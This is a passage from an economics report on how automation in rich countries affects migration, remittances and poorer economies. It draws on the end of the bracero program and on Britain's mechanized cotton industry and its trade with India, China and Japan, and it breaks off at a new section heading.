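A falling currency makes a country's goods easier to sell abroad, but it also gives its workers a reason to leave. When the crown fell from 100 to 500 per dollar in the earlier example, a garment worker's pay dropped from $2 an hour to 40 cents. A cleaning job in the automated economy that pays $8 an hour used to pay four times her wage and now pays twenty times her wage. This gives her more reason to migrate, but only if employers there still hire people to clean.

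Whether people want to migrate depends on what they can earn abroad, minus the cost of moving, compared with what they earn at home. Demand for migrants depends on which jobs employers can't automate more cheaply. Governments decide how many migrants may take those jobs. Migration pressure builds when many more people want to come than employers want to hire or governments will admit.

### Income gaps and wage gaps

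A wider income gap between two countries doesn't always increase what migrants gain in wages. In the two-skill version of the Alonso model, better robots can make the rich region much richer and still lower unskilled wages there, so unskilled workers from the poor region gain slightly less by moving, while skilled workers gain more. Alonso and colleagues remark that migration could reduce the divergence between the regions, but in this version unskilled workers have less incentive to migrate.

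The balance between the two forces also differs from job to job. On farms it depends on the crop, since a machine that picks tomatoes for canning may crush strawberries. In care, the wish to move and the demand for migrants probably rise together. Machines are still poor at bathing and dressing frail people, and rich countries are aging. *Demographic Change* (2026), a working paper that draws on research for South Africa's presidency of the G20, argues that falling birthrates make it foolish to put off discussing how many immigrants countries will need. Demand may shrink fastest in office work, where AI can do many of the tasks and employers can buy the remaining work from people abroad.

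In *The Impact of Technology on Migration to the United States*, a World Bank study, Viollaz, Laguinge and Moroz (2025) show that recent migrants from Central America and the Dominican Republic are much more exposed to some technologies than to others. Over the past fifty years, migrants from these countries have shifted from factory work to jobs such as construction and, to a lesser extent, serving food. By an older measure that covers both robots and software, recent migrants' jobs have an average 70 percent probability of automation, the highest of any group in the study. But language models could speed up only 16 percent of the typical migrant's tasks, compared with 44 percent of the typical American worker's. Both measures are several years old, so the contrast between them is more useful than the exact figures.

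Some skilled people from outside the European Union move there partly for the prospect of AI-related work and technologically advanced workplaces. Grabowska, Reinold and Rahimli (2026) call them "AI-motivated migrants". They are probably a small group, and they tend to have skills that poorer countries need to adopt AI themselves.

### What American farms did without Mexican workers

The Bracero program, which began in 1942, let Mexicans do seasonal farm work in the United States, usually for six weeks to six months. At its peak, almost half a million came each year. President Kennedy's administration said these workers held down the pay of American farm workers, and the program ended on December 31, 1964.

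Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether American workers benefited from the end of the bracero program. They used government archives to count the braceros who had worked in each state, then sorted the states into three groups. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros had made up more than 20 percent of seasonal farm workers in 1955. Other states had a smaller share, and the rest had none. If the program had been holding down wages, farm pay should have risen fastest after 1964 in the states that lost the most workers.

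Excluding braceros did not raise farm wages in the states that had employed them relative to other states. NBER's *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017), a summary of the research, reports that farm wages rose by roughly 14 percent between 1964 and 1969 in both groups of states that had employed braceros, and by about 21 percent in the states that never had any. Employment of American seasonal workers didn't rise relative to other states either. Clemens and his coauthors calculated that in a state where braceros were 30 percent of the workforce, wages should have risen by about 12 percent if farmers had changed nothing else, and by 3 percent if they had only adjusted the amount of their existing kind of equipment. The data ruled out increases of either size.

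Clemens and colleagues found little sign that the missing wage gain was due to unauthorized workers replacing the braceros, at least in the first few years. More than 99.5 percent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning to Mexico, and arrests at the border did not rise much afterward.

Farmers turned to machines instead. Tomato harvesters that roughly doubled output per worker had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few farmers had bought them. California's growers adopted them rapidly once the braceros were gone, while growers in Ohio, which the change did not affect, showed no such shift. The evidence for cotton and sugar beets is similar but weaker.

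An example shows why wages can stay flat when workers leave. Suppose a ton of tomatoes takes 10 hours to pick by hand, or 5 hours plus $10 of machine time. The two methods cost the same when pay is $2 an hour, so at that wage some farmers use one and some the other. With 1,200 hours of labor and 150 tons to pick, farmers pick 90 tons by hand and 60 by machine. If they lose a third of the labor, they pick 10 tons by hand and 140 by machine, and pay is still $2. Pay rises only when labor drops below 750 hours, because there are too few workers to pick the whole crop even by machine.

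Farmers mostly produced less of the crops that had no good machine, such as asparagus, lettuce and strawberries. Output fell sharply and stayed low in five of the six such crops that Clemens and colleagues examined. Workers who stayed in these crops may have gained. Donald Wise's doctoral research on California's winter melons, described in Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017), estimated that wages rose 67 percent and American employment multiplied by about two and a half, while production fell 23 percent. Wages in one crop can rise this much without moving a state's average wage much, particularly if farmers plant something else on the land.

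The shortage also encouraged invention. San (2023), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, matched patents to crops and found that patenting rose sharply for the crops that lost the most workers, especially for the most labor-intensive tasks. Changes in farm values suggest that farm owners were still worse off than if the program had continued.

Immigration limits can therefore speed up automation, which can make the limits' effects hard to reverse. In the tomato example, suppose $8 of the $10 of machine time pays for the harvester and $2 for fuel and repairs. A farmer who already owns a harvester would go back to hand-picking only if pay fell below 40 cents an hour. If the government reopened the border a few years later, most of the jobs would not return until the machines wore out.

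Automation might also encourage tighter limits on migration, since employers who no longer need migrants have no reason to lobby for their admission. That doesn't seem to be why the bracero program ended in 1964. Clemens and colleagues cite congressional votes in which support for the program collapsed among representatives of states that did not rely on braceros, while representatives of states that did supported it until the end.

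### Robots reduced arrivals, not departures

Migration within a country shows how automation affects the demand for newcomers when no border restricts movement. Faber, Sarto and Tabellini (2022), in *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, compared 722 American local labor markets between 1990 and 2015, using robot adoption in five European countries to predict where robots would be installed in the United States. One more robot per thousand workers reduced an area's population growth by 0.78 percentage points a decade, compared with average growth of 9.3 percent.

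Each robot reduced the number of people moving into a region by about four working-age people, but robots did not make more people leave. Faber and his coauthors found that Chinese imports also destroyed many factory jobs but did not reduce population growth. Job losses from robots spread into shops and business services, including skilled jobs that people from other regions would otherwise have come to take. Robots affected the migration of skilled people more than twice as strongly as the migration of less skilled people.

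If foreign workers react the same way, automation would mainly reduce new migration, and most migrants already abroad would stay. But foreign workers may react differently. A Honduran who can't find work in the United States has fewer alternatives than an engineer who avoids Detroit and can choose Dallas, and even a poor US job may pay several times the Honduran wage.

The evidence from international migration is weaker. Viollaz and colleagues found no link between robot adoption in American labor markets and the total number of migrants arriving from Central America and the Dominican Republic in either 2000–2010 or 2010–2019. In the second period, one more robot per thousand industrial workers was associated with about 60 fewer highly educated migrants from the region in each local market. This was the only clear result among eight comparisons, so it could be chance, and the researchers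 don't claim that robots caused it. They explain it by noting that nearly half of these educated migrants work in jobs that need little education, such as cleaning and food preparation, and that growth in demand for such jobs slowed. Other studies they review from the United States and Germany found that computers, robots and AI left immigration unchanged or increased it, partly because migrants specialized in manual work that machines could not yet do.

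### Does emigration rise when poor countries grow?

Middle-income countries have higher emigration rates than the poorest ones, a pattern that economists call the migration hump. The two main interpretations of this pattern lead to opposite forecasts of how emigration from a poor country would change if automation stalled its growth.

*The Emigration Life Cycle* (Clemens 2020) tracks the number of people living outside their country of birth, following the same countries from 1960 to 2019. As a poor country's income per head doubles, the number of its emigrants relative to people at home rises by about 35 percent on average, and by 74 percent for emigrants to rich countries. The rise slows after income reaches about $5,000 per head, adjusted for local prices, and reverses after about $10,000.

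Higher income at home makes staying more attractive, but Clemens argues that other changes outweigh this at first. Growing countries educate more people, who can earn more abroad, and they often have many young adults looking for work. People also move from farms to cities. Cheaper travel and the ability to get past visa barriers seem to matter less, since he found the same pattern between 1850 and 1914, when there were few barriers and travel was far more expensive.

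Benček and Schneiderheinze (2019), in *Higher economic growth in poor countries, lower migration flows to the OECD*, reached the opposite conclusion from yearly migration to 16 rich countries between 1980 and 2014. They reproduced the hump when they compared countries with one another, but when they followed each country over time, emigration fell as income rose, whatever the country's starting income. They think the hump reflects differences between countries that have little to do with growth. Small countries with very high emigration, such as Barbados and Cape Verde, are often middle-income, while the poorest countries are farther from rich ones and more often landlocked.

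The data may explain part of the disagreement. Clemens warns that official figures on arrivals often count residence permits, some of which go to people who moved years earlier. By one such count, migration from Mexico to the United States rose by 55 percent between 1995 and 2010, although it fell by about half. His own figures come once a decade and miss emigrants who die, though he found that adjusting for deaths did not change the result. Another possible explanation is that a few good years keep people at home, while decades of growth produce the educated young people who leave.

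Suppose a country with an income of $3,000 a head has 4 emigrants for every 100 people at home. On Clemens's average, it would have about 5.4 if its income doubled, so it would have fewer emigrants if growth stalled than if growth continued. On Benček and Schneiderheinze's account, it would have more. For a country already above $10,000, such as Thailand, slower growth would raise emigration on both accounts.

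If foreign machines stall a country's income growth, emigration could rise more than either pattern suggests. Clemens's estimate comes from countries where schooling, city jobs and income mostly rose together. If sewing robots close a country's factories, young people who finished school expecting those jobs will still have the education that makes emigration attractive, and less reason to stay. Income would stop rising, but the forces that raise emigration would continue for a decade or two.

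### Pritchett's case for people before robots

The development economist Lant Pritchett thinks rich countries are automating the wrong jobs. In a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that they should admit willing workers before spending money to replace them with machines. EconoFact's *Automation or (Immigrant) Labor* (2023) summarizes his reasoning that labor is scarce in rich countries but abundant worldwide, so engineers and entrepreneurs are using their talent to solve a shortage that immigration could relieve more cheaply. Brookings' *People over robots* describes his view that automation is a choice firms make in labor markets distorted by immigration limits.

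Truck driving is one of his examples. The median American driver earns about $23 an hour, and a driver in a developing country about $4. Suppose a self-driving system costs $15 an hour. A trucking company that installs it would save $8 an hour. If the company could instead hire a foreign driver for $15, it would save the same $8, and the driver would earn $11 an hour more than at home. American drivers would face the same competition in both cases.

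In a newer paper, whose abstract Jayakumar (2026) quotes, Pritchett estimates that Africa will account for 80 percent of the growth in the world's working-age population by 2050, while the most productive countries will have fewer native-born workers than today. He estimates that letting people move could produce gains of trillions of dollars.

The Bracero evidence partly supports him, since it suggests that a policy led farmers to buy harvesters and that keeping foreigners out did little for American workers. It also supports the objection that machines can bring benefits that outlast the shortage. Choices' *Innovations for a shrinking agricultural workforce* cites a 1970 estimate by the economists Schmitz and Seckler that put the gross social gains from the tomato harvester at around 1,000 percent, far more than the possible losses of laid-off workers, who received no compensation. Other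 countries can also copy a harvester, so its benefits can spread further than those of a migrant's labor.

The argument weakens as machines get cheaper. If a self-driving system costs $3 an hour, no company can match that by hiring a driver who earns $4 an hour at home. Labor shortages also explain the automation of driving and harvesting better than they explain language models. Companies build a language model once and sell it everywhere, so letting in more accountants would not have stopped them from automating accounting.

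If a country admits a million truck drivers this year, they may be unemployed when self-driving trucks become cheap. Pritchett favors temporary work permits, which the country could stop renewing. But workers on temporary permits have little bargaining power. In the 1950s, a government commission collected cases of farmers who paid braceros less than the required wage. Voters in many rich countries also object to immigration regardless of its economic effects, so their governments may not adopt Pritchett's policy.

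### A country that lives partly on remittances

Automation in one country affects incomes in another through remittances, the money that migrants send home. Tajikistan received $6.8 billion in remittances in 2024, equal to 47.9 percent of its GDP, according to *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). In Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, remittances equal about 25 percent of GDP, and more than 80 percent of the money comes from the United States.

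Suppose a country's residents have an income of 100, with 80 from production at home and 20 from remittances. The country exports 20 and imports 40, and remittances pay for the difference. Residents spend 60 percent of their income on local goods and services and 40 percent on imports. Then employers abroad automate some of the migrants' jobs, and remittances fall by a quarter.

| | Before | After, if exports can't grow | After, if workers move into exports |
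|---|---|---|---|
| Remittances | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Exports | 20 | 20 | 23 |
| Imports | 40 | 35 | 38 |
| Local sales | 60 | 52.5 | 57 |
| Total income | 100 | 87.5 | 95 |

A loss of 5 can cost the country 12.5, because families who receive less money also buy less from local shops and builders. The same mechanism appears in Levy Yeyati's model of imported AI, where the country also runs short of foreign currency. If wages or the currency can fall and exporters hire the people who lost local work, the loss is closer to 5. But a weaker currency makes imports more expensive, and migrants who return home need jobs too, so real income per person could still fall by more than the figure in the last column.

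Murugan and colleagues tried to measure this risk. They estimated the exposure of 141 countries, meaning how much of each country's work current AI could speed up. For countries that depend on remittances, they then adjusted the estimate using the exposure of the countries where the money is earned. Tajikistan's own exposure is 0.222, lower than in about four-fifths of the countries. Counting remittances, most of which come from Russia, raises it to 0.300, higher than in about three-quarters of them. The adjustment raised the estimate for 18 of the 19 countries that get more than a tenth of their GDP from remittances.

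This calculation probably overstates the danger from today's language models because it assigns migrants the average exposure of the whole country they work in. Hondurans in the United States are less likely than Americans to be lawyers or software engineers, and Viollaz and colleagues found that Central American migrants do work that language models affect much less. Cheap robots that can lay bricks or clean kitchens would reverse this, and remittances could then fall quickly. Until then, remittances might rise if automation makes the host country richer and its people spend more on building, restaurants and care.

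### When residence is worth more than a job

A migrant to a fully automated economy might earn little and still gain a great deal from moving. Suppose such a country has 10 million residents and shares out $120 billion a year in machine profits, or $12,000 each. Human work is worth so little there that a full-time worker earns $4,000 a year, compared with $2,000 in a non-automated economy. Moving would raise a worker's income by $2,000 from wages alone and by $14,000 with the public payment, so people would have a strong incentive to move even though no employer needs them.

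Existing residents would see migration differently, because each payment would drop to about $10,900 if a million newcomers arrived and shared the same fund. Today's migrants usually add output, and employers who want to hire them lobby for visas. In the automated economy, each newcomer would add little output and take a share of a fund whose size depends on machines. Admitting someone would be much like giving away a share in a company, and the main argument for it would be moral.

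Existing arrangements suggest how governments might respond. Alaska pays a yearly dividend from its oil fund, $1,000 in 2025, to residents who have lived there for a full calendar year. Several Gulf states rely on foreigners for most private-sector work but reserve many public benefits for citizens, and few migrants become citizens. An automated economy could copy the Gulf rules and admit carers and cooks without giving them a claim on the machine profits, as long as there was still demand for their work.

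A government could also weaken the incentive to move by sending some of the payments abroad. If the country in the example paid $1,000 a year to each of 12 million people in a poorer neighbor, the payments would cost $12 billion, a tenth of the fund. That is slightly more than its residents would lose by admitting the million newcomers, but it would reach twelve times as many people. A poorer country that owned some of the machines would not have to depend on another government's payments.

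## Mechanized Britain and its trading partners, 1750 to 1914

In 1750 India was the world's largest maker of cotton cloth, and Britain was one of its customers. By 1880 British mills supplied more than half the cotton cloth sold in India. Nineteenth-century Britain was far from an automated economy, because its machines did only a few kinds of work and needed people to run them. But it is the best-documented case of machines in one country competing with much lower-paid workers in others, and the competition lasted long enough for other countries to catch up.

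### How British cloth became cheaper than Indian cloth

Around 1770, a weaver's household in Lancashire, the center of the British cotton industry, earned about 9 shillings a week, six times as much as one in India. Broadberry and Gupta, in *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence*, set this wage gap against the gap in output per worker. The labor cost of a piece of cloth is the wage divided by output, so

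*British labor cost / Indian labor cost = (British wage / Indian wage) / (British output per worker / Indian output per worker)*

A British handloom needed one full-time weaver, while an Indian loom needed two or three, so each British worker produced roughly 2.5 times as much. That was not enough to make up for British wages being six times as high as Indian wages.

| Britain relative to India | About 1770 | About 1820 |
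|---|---|---|
| Wage | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Output per worker | 2.5 | 16 |
| Labor cost of the same cloth | 2.4 | 0.32 |

The biggest change was in spinning. In 1780 a British spinner using Samuel Crompton's new spinning mule needed about 2,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of cotton into fine yarn. Power-assisted mules cut this to 300 hours by 1795, and automatic ones to 135 by 1825. By a rough estimate, an Indian hand spinner needed 50,000 hours. Weaving changed more slowly, because nobody built a commercially successful power loom until 1822.

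Broadberry and Gupta inferred output per worker in 1820 from the price of British cotton exports, because nobody had recorded it for the whole industry. That price fell by a factor of 6.5 after adjusting for inflation, and they assumed that Indian productivity hadn't changed. The reversal doesn't depend on the exact number. If British productivity had risen only 3.5-fold, in line with the fall in the real price of plain calico after the early 1780s, British labor costs would still have been 40 percent below India's.

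Expensive raw cotton delayed the change. Demand from the new mills grew faster than supply, and in 1792–93 British spinners paid 24 pence a pound for cotton that cost 5 pence in India. The price fell after the Napoleonic Wars as American plantations expanded.

British manufacturers won their home market first, then markets such as West Africa, where neither British nor Indian producers had much of an advantage in shipping costs. Distance protected Indian weavers in their home market for longer. British cloth made up 3.9 percent of Indian consumption in the early 1830s, 35 percent in the late 1850s and 58 percent in 1880–81. These shares are approximate because they are based on an assumed consumption of two and a half pounds of cotton goods per person a year.

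In the garment example, workers facing better machines could keep their jobs by accepting lower pay, but Indian weavers had little room to do that. They earned about a fifth of the British wage in silver. Broadberry and Gupta found a much smaller gap when they measured wages in grain, because food was also cheaper in India. This is an early example of the pattern behind the Balassa-Samuelson effect. Merchants compared prices in silver, but a large cut in silver wages would have pushed many weavers toward hunger.

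The wage gap also helps explain why Britain mechanized first. In 1820 a Lancashire cotton worker earned about £27 a year and an Indian one about £5. A machine that cost £20 a year to own and run and replaced one worker would pay for itself in Lancashire but lose money in Bengal. If inventors improved it enough to replace five workers, it would pay for itself in both places. The same logic applies to robots in the model by Alonso and colleagues, except that British inventors had to create the machines first. Historians still dispute how much high wages motivated them. By one count, only about 43 percent of eighteenth-century British textile innovations saved labor or other inputs, and most of the rest created new products.

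### How much of India's decline came from machines

India's share of world manufacturing fell from about 25 percent in 1750 to 2 percent in 1900, by the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates. Part of that drop came from growth elsewhere, but India also lost its textile exports and many of its spinning and weaving jobs.

Clingingsmith and Williamson (2008), in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India*, divide India's industrial decline into two phases. From about 1750 to 1810, they argue, the causes were mainly Indian. The Mughal Empire had broken up, wars and heavier taxation hurt farming, and droughts became more common. Food became more expensive, so textile workers needed higher money wages to survive. From about 1810 to 1860, cheap British factory goods were the main cause.

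When grain prices rise, a weaver can lose export customers even if no competitor uses machines. Suppose a family earns 6 shillings a month and spends 4 of them on grain. If the price of grain rises by half, the family needs 8 shillings to live as before. Buyers in London won't pay more for the cloth, since they can turn to other suppliers, so either the family goes hungry or the merchant loses the sale.

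Some of Broadberry and Gupta's evidence fits this account. Indian cotton workers' money wages rose by a third between about 1770 and 1790, although the figures combine sources from different regions. After 1760, the East India Company, the British trading company that was becoming Bengal's ruler, sometimes offered weavers there less than their costs. Yet exports didn't collapse in those years. The Company shipped about 930,000 pieces of cloth a year to Britain from its three main Indian centers in both the early 1770s and the early 1790s.

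Higher Indian wages alone can't account for the reversal. If they had stayed at their 1770 level, British labor costs in 1820 would have been 42 percent of India's instead of 32 percent. Without the machines, British cloth would have remained more expensive than Indian cloth whatever happened to the harvests. Poor harvests and political disorder probably made Indian exporters more vulnerable, but they don't explain why Indians began to buy cloth from Manchester.

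The effect of colonial policy is harder to isolate. The East India Company was the dominant buyer in parts of India and could hold down what it paid weavers. Parliament taxed Indian cloth heavily during the Napoleonic Wars, while British goods entered India at low duties, and India had no government of its own that could respond with a tariff. But the historian Debendra Bijoy Mitra, quoted by Broadberry and Gupta, attributes the closing of the Company's cloth-buying station in Dacca in 1818 to the falling price of similar English goods, not to freight or the protective duty. A tariff might have kept more of the home market for Indian weavers while raising cloth prices for everyone else, but it could not have saved the weavers' sales in Africa or Europe.

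### Poorer countries whose exports rose in value

Williamson (2008), in *Globalization and the Great Divergence*, collected prices for 23 poorer countries and found that, outside East Asia, their terms of trade rose almost two and a half times between the late 1790s and the late 1850s. This is the opposite of what happens in the two-good version of the Alonso model, where better machines push down the price of what the poor region sells.

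Britain's machines made goods that most of its trading partners imported. Factories lowered the price of cloth and needed more cotton, wool, dyes and metals, while Europeans drank more coffee and tea as they grew richer. Railways, cheaper shipping and lower European tariffs raised the prices that growers received. As in the economic models of AI, mechanization helped countries that imported the machine-made goods and hurt countries that exported the same goods. India lost as an exporter of cloth but gained as an exporter of raw cotton.

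China was an exception. Its terms of trade fell by about four-fifths between 1796 and 1821, mainly because opium became much more expensive as it grew from about 30 to 50 percent of imports. The prices of China's main exports, including tea and silk, also fell.

The size of the boom is uncertain. Francis (2014), in *The Periphery's Terms of Trade in the Nineteenth Century*, found that Williamson's chart had used the Latin American series by mistake, and Williamson confirmed the error. The corrected index rises by 75 percent between the 1800s and the 1860s.

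Francis argues that even the corrected figure is too low, because most of the series use prices from Britain or the United States. Suppose a bale of cotton sells for 10 in Liverpool and costs 5 to ship from Egypt, so the Egyptian grower receives 5. A bolt of cloth that costs 10 in Manchester also costs 5 to ship, so it sells for 15 in Egypt. If shipping either good falls to 1, the grower receives 9 for the cotton and pays 11 for the cloth. The grower's terms of trade rise from 0.33 to 0.82, but the ratio calculated from British prices is 1 in both years. Canada's terms of trade show no trend in the decades before 1913 when measured with foreign prices, but improve by 1 percent a year when measured with Canadian prices.

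Williamson found that India's terms of trade did not grow between 1800 and 1890, and concluded that much of its deindustrialization had domestic causes. Francis thinks this lack of growth is probably an artifact of using foreign prices. If he is right, the world market, and therefore British machinery, caused more of the deindustrialization than Williamson concluded. Francis's evidence for the early decades comes from prices outside India, so a longer series of Indian prices could still prove him wrong.

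### Why a price boom could slow growth later

Better terms of trade raise income at once, but they can cause a slow form of Dutch disease, in which workers and money move from local industry to mines and plantations. Williamson's *Trade and Poverty* links the income gap between rich and poor countries to this specialization.

Suppose a country's incomes start at 100 and its growing industries would raise them by 1 percent a year. A raw-material boom lifts incomes to 115 but halves the growth rate, because farms and mines offer fewer chances to learn new techniques. Incomes stay higher than they would have been without the boom for about 28 years, and are lower after that. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the nineteenth-century trade-off this precisely.

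Williamson's own evidence for slower growth comes from the years after 1870, for which he and two coauthors could compare 35 countries. A lasting rise in the terms of trade went with faster growth in rich countries but not in poor ones. He infers that the larger boom before 1870 did more harm because it drew more resources out of industry, but he has no growth regressions for that period.

Unstable prices slowed growth in poor countries. In 1913 the top two products made up 70 percent of the average poor country's exports, compared with about 12 percent in industrial countries two decades earlier. A bad year for coffee or sugar therefore cut national income and tax revenue, and few governments could borrow cheaply until prices recovered. Between 1870 and 1939, a one-standard-deviation increase in the volatility of the terms of trade lowered poor countries' growth by 0.39 percentage points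 a year, from an average of 1.05 percent. At those rates, income per head would rise by 57 percent in the 43 years to 1913 without the extra volatility and by 33 percent with it.

High prices also encouraged buyers to economize. Williamson attributes part of the later slump to resource-saving inventions in industrial countries. This is a historical example of the risk that Korinek and Stiglitz describe for oil and copper exporters. The boom had ended in most of the poorer countries by the 1890s, long before the Great Depression.

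### More people or more schooling

Trade could raise a poor country's total output without raising income per head if the population grew just as fast. Galor and Mountford (2008), in *Trading Population for Productivity*, argue that trade led rich countries to specialize in goods that needed educated workers, so parents there had fewer children and kept them in school longer. In their account, poorer countries specialized in goods that needed little schooling, and families there had more children.

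Their cross-country regressions support the mechanism. Trade is associated with higher fertility and less education in non-OECD countries, and with lower fertility and more education in OECD countries. But the regressions use modern data, so they show only that the mechanism is plausible for the nineteenth century.

Pascali (2017), in *Globalisation and economic development*, tested the effect of trade in the nineteenth century using the switch from sail to steam. Sailing ships had to follow the winds, so a ship from England to the Cape of Good Hope first headed southwest toward Brazil. Steamships could go directly, which cut some journeys by more than half and barely shortened others. How much a country's trade costs fell depended on its geography, so Pascali could compare countries that steam brought much closer to their customers with countries where little changed.

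Steamships caused at least half of the growth in world trade between 1850 and 1905, according to a summary of Pascali's results on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017). On average across 36 countries, cheaper trade reduced income per head, urbanization and population density in the short run. Countries that were already poor did worst. Countries with strong limits on their rulers' power gained, and only they moved toward exporting manufactured goods. Pascali's explanation is that factories depend more than plantations on investors and specialized suppliers, who need to trust that contracts will hold.

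These results agree with Williamson that trade widened the income gap, but they fit poorly with Galor and Mountford, whose theory predicts that trade makes poor countries more populous. Pascali's estimates are short-run averages, and a population response could take a generation. The study also isolates the effect of cheaper shipping, not factory machinery. A country with the same rulers and ports might have fared differently if its customers had been buying handmade goods.

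### How other countries got the machines

Britain tried to keep its lead by law. A 1774 act banned the export of tools and machines for making cotton goods, and older laws barred skilled workers from taking their trades abroad. These bans did not work well. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and rebuilt the spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. Lieven Bauwens, a businessman from Ghent, smuggled spinning mules to the continent in pieces. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 and lifted the last restrictions on exporting machinery in 1843. By then, British engineering firms wanted foreign orders. Mills around the world then bought complete sets of equipment from Lancashire.

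Knowing how a machine worked wasn't enough to make it profitable for new producers, because they had to compete with British mills that had decades of practice. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) studies what happened in France after Napoleon banned British goods from the territories he controlled in 1806. Smugglers still brought the goods in, but they had to move their routes south, so British yarn became harder to get in northern France than in the south. The better-protected regions built more mechanized spinning capacity. They still had more of it decades after the blockade ended, and their industrial output per head stayed higher until the second half of the nineteenth century.

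Broadberry and Gupta doubt that protection helped Britain in the same way. Parliament restricted imports of Indian cloth from 1701 to 1774, but the cloth kept arriving, partly through smuggling. They argue that competition from low-wage India gave Britain the reason to invent machines, so an effective ban might have delayed their invention. They also point to the United States, where high tariffs gave cotton mills much of the home market but never made them competitive abroad for long.

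Britain was trying to compete with cheap labor before the machines to do so existed, while France was trying to copy existing machines and had to get through an expensive period of learning. Protection is more useful in France's situation, which most countries facing foreign automation today would share. But the evidence from the blockade comes from comparing regions within France, so it can't show whether the country as a whole gained after paying more for yarn.

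Bairoch estimates that Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 22.9 percent in 1880 to 13.6 percent in 1913, while the American share rose from 14.7 to 32 percent and the German share from 8.5 to 14.8 percent. The United States and Germany both had tariffs, large home markets and their own supplies of coal and iron. Germany also trained many engineers and chemists and led in newer industries such as synthetic dyes.

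Japan is the more encouraging example for a poor country, because it caught up in cotton without a high tariff. After Western warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, treaties kept most of its import duties at about 5 percent, and it regained full control of its tariffs only in 1911. According to Williamson, its terms of trade improved at least sixfold between 1857 and 1913, a much larger boom than in the countries that he thinks lost their industries because of such booms. Japanese firms bought British spinning machines and ran them day and night, which spread the machines' high cost over more hours of cheap labor. By 1897 Japan exported more cotton yarn than it imported.

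The Japanese state hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad and built model factories. India had access to the same machines, and merchants opened modern cotton mills in Bombay from the 1850s, but Britain controlled the Indian government. Colonial rule slowed the recovery of India's cotton industry but did not prevent it. British cloth's share of the Indian market fell from a peak of 60 percent in the early 1880s but was still about half on the eve of the First World War.

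### Opium, treaties and gunboats

British merchants bought large amounts of Chinese tea but had trouble finding anything that China wanted in return. They came to rely on opium from India. The East India Company controlled its production in Bengal, private traders smuggled it into China, and the proceeds paid for tea. In 1839 Chinese officials confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of the drug. Britain went to war, and in the Treaty of Nanjing in 1842 China ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports and accepted limits on its tariffs, which a further agreement set at around 5 percent. After a second war, from 1856 to 1860, Britain and France gained more ports, and the opium trade became legal.

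Other governments signed similar terms with less fighting or none. The Ottoman Empire agreed in 1838 to duties of 5 percent on British goods, and Siam, now Thailand, agreed to 3 percent in 1855. These treaties ruled out the high tariffs that the United States and Germany later used to shelter their factories. The treaties' effect on local industry is harder to establish. In Ottoman lands such as Syria, cheap English cottons undermined the weavers' guilds, and UC Santa Cruz's *India, Britain and America* says British cottons also flooded the Chinese treaty ports. In the interior, though, Chinese farm families kept weaving their own cloth in the slack season, and a British official in Hong Kong complained in 1852 about how little they bought.

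Gallagher and Robinson (1953), in *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, argue that Britain pursued its interests abroad just as actively in the free-trading mid-nineteenth century as in the later scramble for colonies. It annexed territory when it had to and otherwise relied on treaties, loans and naval pressure, a policy they summed up as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary." D. C. M. Platt replied in the 1960s that British governments mostly asked for equal access for all traders and turned down many merchants who wanted help. The case for informal empire is stronger for China, where Britain used force to get its terms, than for Latin America, where local politicians often favored trade with Britain for their own reasons.

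Mechanization gave Britain both a motive and the means to open foreign markets by force. Manchester's manufacturers wanted bigger markets and lobbied for action against China in 1839. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamship that could travel up shallow rivers against the wind and current, helped Britain win the First Opium War. Headrick (1981) argues in *The Tools of Empire* that such inventions made conquests cheap enough for European governments to attempt.

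But neither the opium nor the conquest of India required a mechanized economy. Indian peasants grew the poppies by hand. The East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, seven years before James Hargreaves built his spinning jenny, and the Spanish, Portuguese and Dutch had acquired empires long before that. The decision for war with China was close, since an opposition motion against the government's conduct failed in the House of Commons by only nine votes. Mechanization lowered the cost of coercion and created businesses that stood to gain from it, but governments still had a choice.

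### Where the comparison with automation breaks down

British machines displaced foreign workers slowly. British cloth took half a century to go from its first substantial sales in India to more than half the market there, so weavers' children could take up other work, usually farming. The cloth also had to cross an ocean and pass through a port, where an independent government could have taxed it. AI services, by contrast, arrive over a cable and may replace people in several kinds of work at once.

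A country that bought a spinning machine also owned it, and an engineer could take it apart to see how it worked, whereas a company that rents an AI model learns little about how to build one. Open-weight models are closer to the smuggled spinning mule, but running them still takes advanced chips that few countries can make. But copying a model file requires no foundry or iron, so a country with enough computing power might catch up much faster than France or Japan, which took decades.

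Workers could also emigrate. Tens of millions of Europeans moved to the Americas before 1914, and Indian and Chinese workers went to plantations and mines elsewhere in the tropics, many of them under harsh contracts. Most rich countries now admit a much smaller share of the people who want to come.

Above all, mechanized Britain needed workers abroad to produce its raw materials. Its mills used 15.5 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the 1780s and 526 million by the 1840s. Britain grew none of this cotton, and most of it came from the American South, where planters forced enslaved people to pick it by hand. The number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. British demand for raw materials made land and labor abroad more valuable, even where the workers received none of the gain.

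The mills also increased demand for workers at home. Better spinning machines produced more yarn than weavers could use, and Lancashire cotton earnings rose by almost half between about 1770 and 1790. They fell back by 1820 as factories began to threaten handloom weaving and the supply of workers caught up. Each invention raised the value of the work that machines couldn't yet do, until another invention mechanized that work.

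The American Civil War showed how much Britain depended on its suppliers. When the Union navy blockaded Southern ports, hundreds of thousands of Lancashire mill workers lost their jobs or went on short time, and raw cotton cost on average two and a half times as much in the 1860s as in the 1850s. Farmers in Egypt and India who could grow cotton prospered for a few years. Foreign mine owners could expect similar windfalls from selling to an automated economy, but miners could not if machines did the digging.

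## Whether the gap closes or widens

France and Japan took decades to catch up with Britain's cotton mills, and many countries never did. Secrecy and export bans explain part of the delay. Cheap labor explains another part because it makes machines less worth buying, and a simple calculation shows how many years this can add.

### Waiting for the machine to undercut the worker

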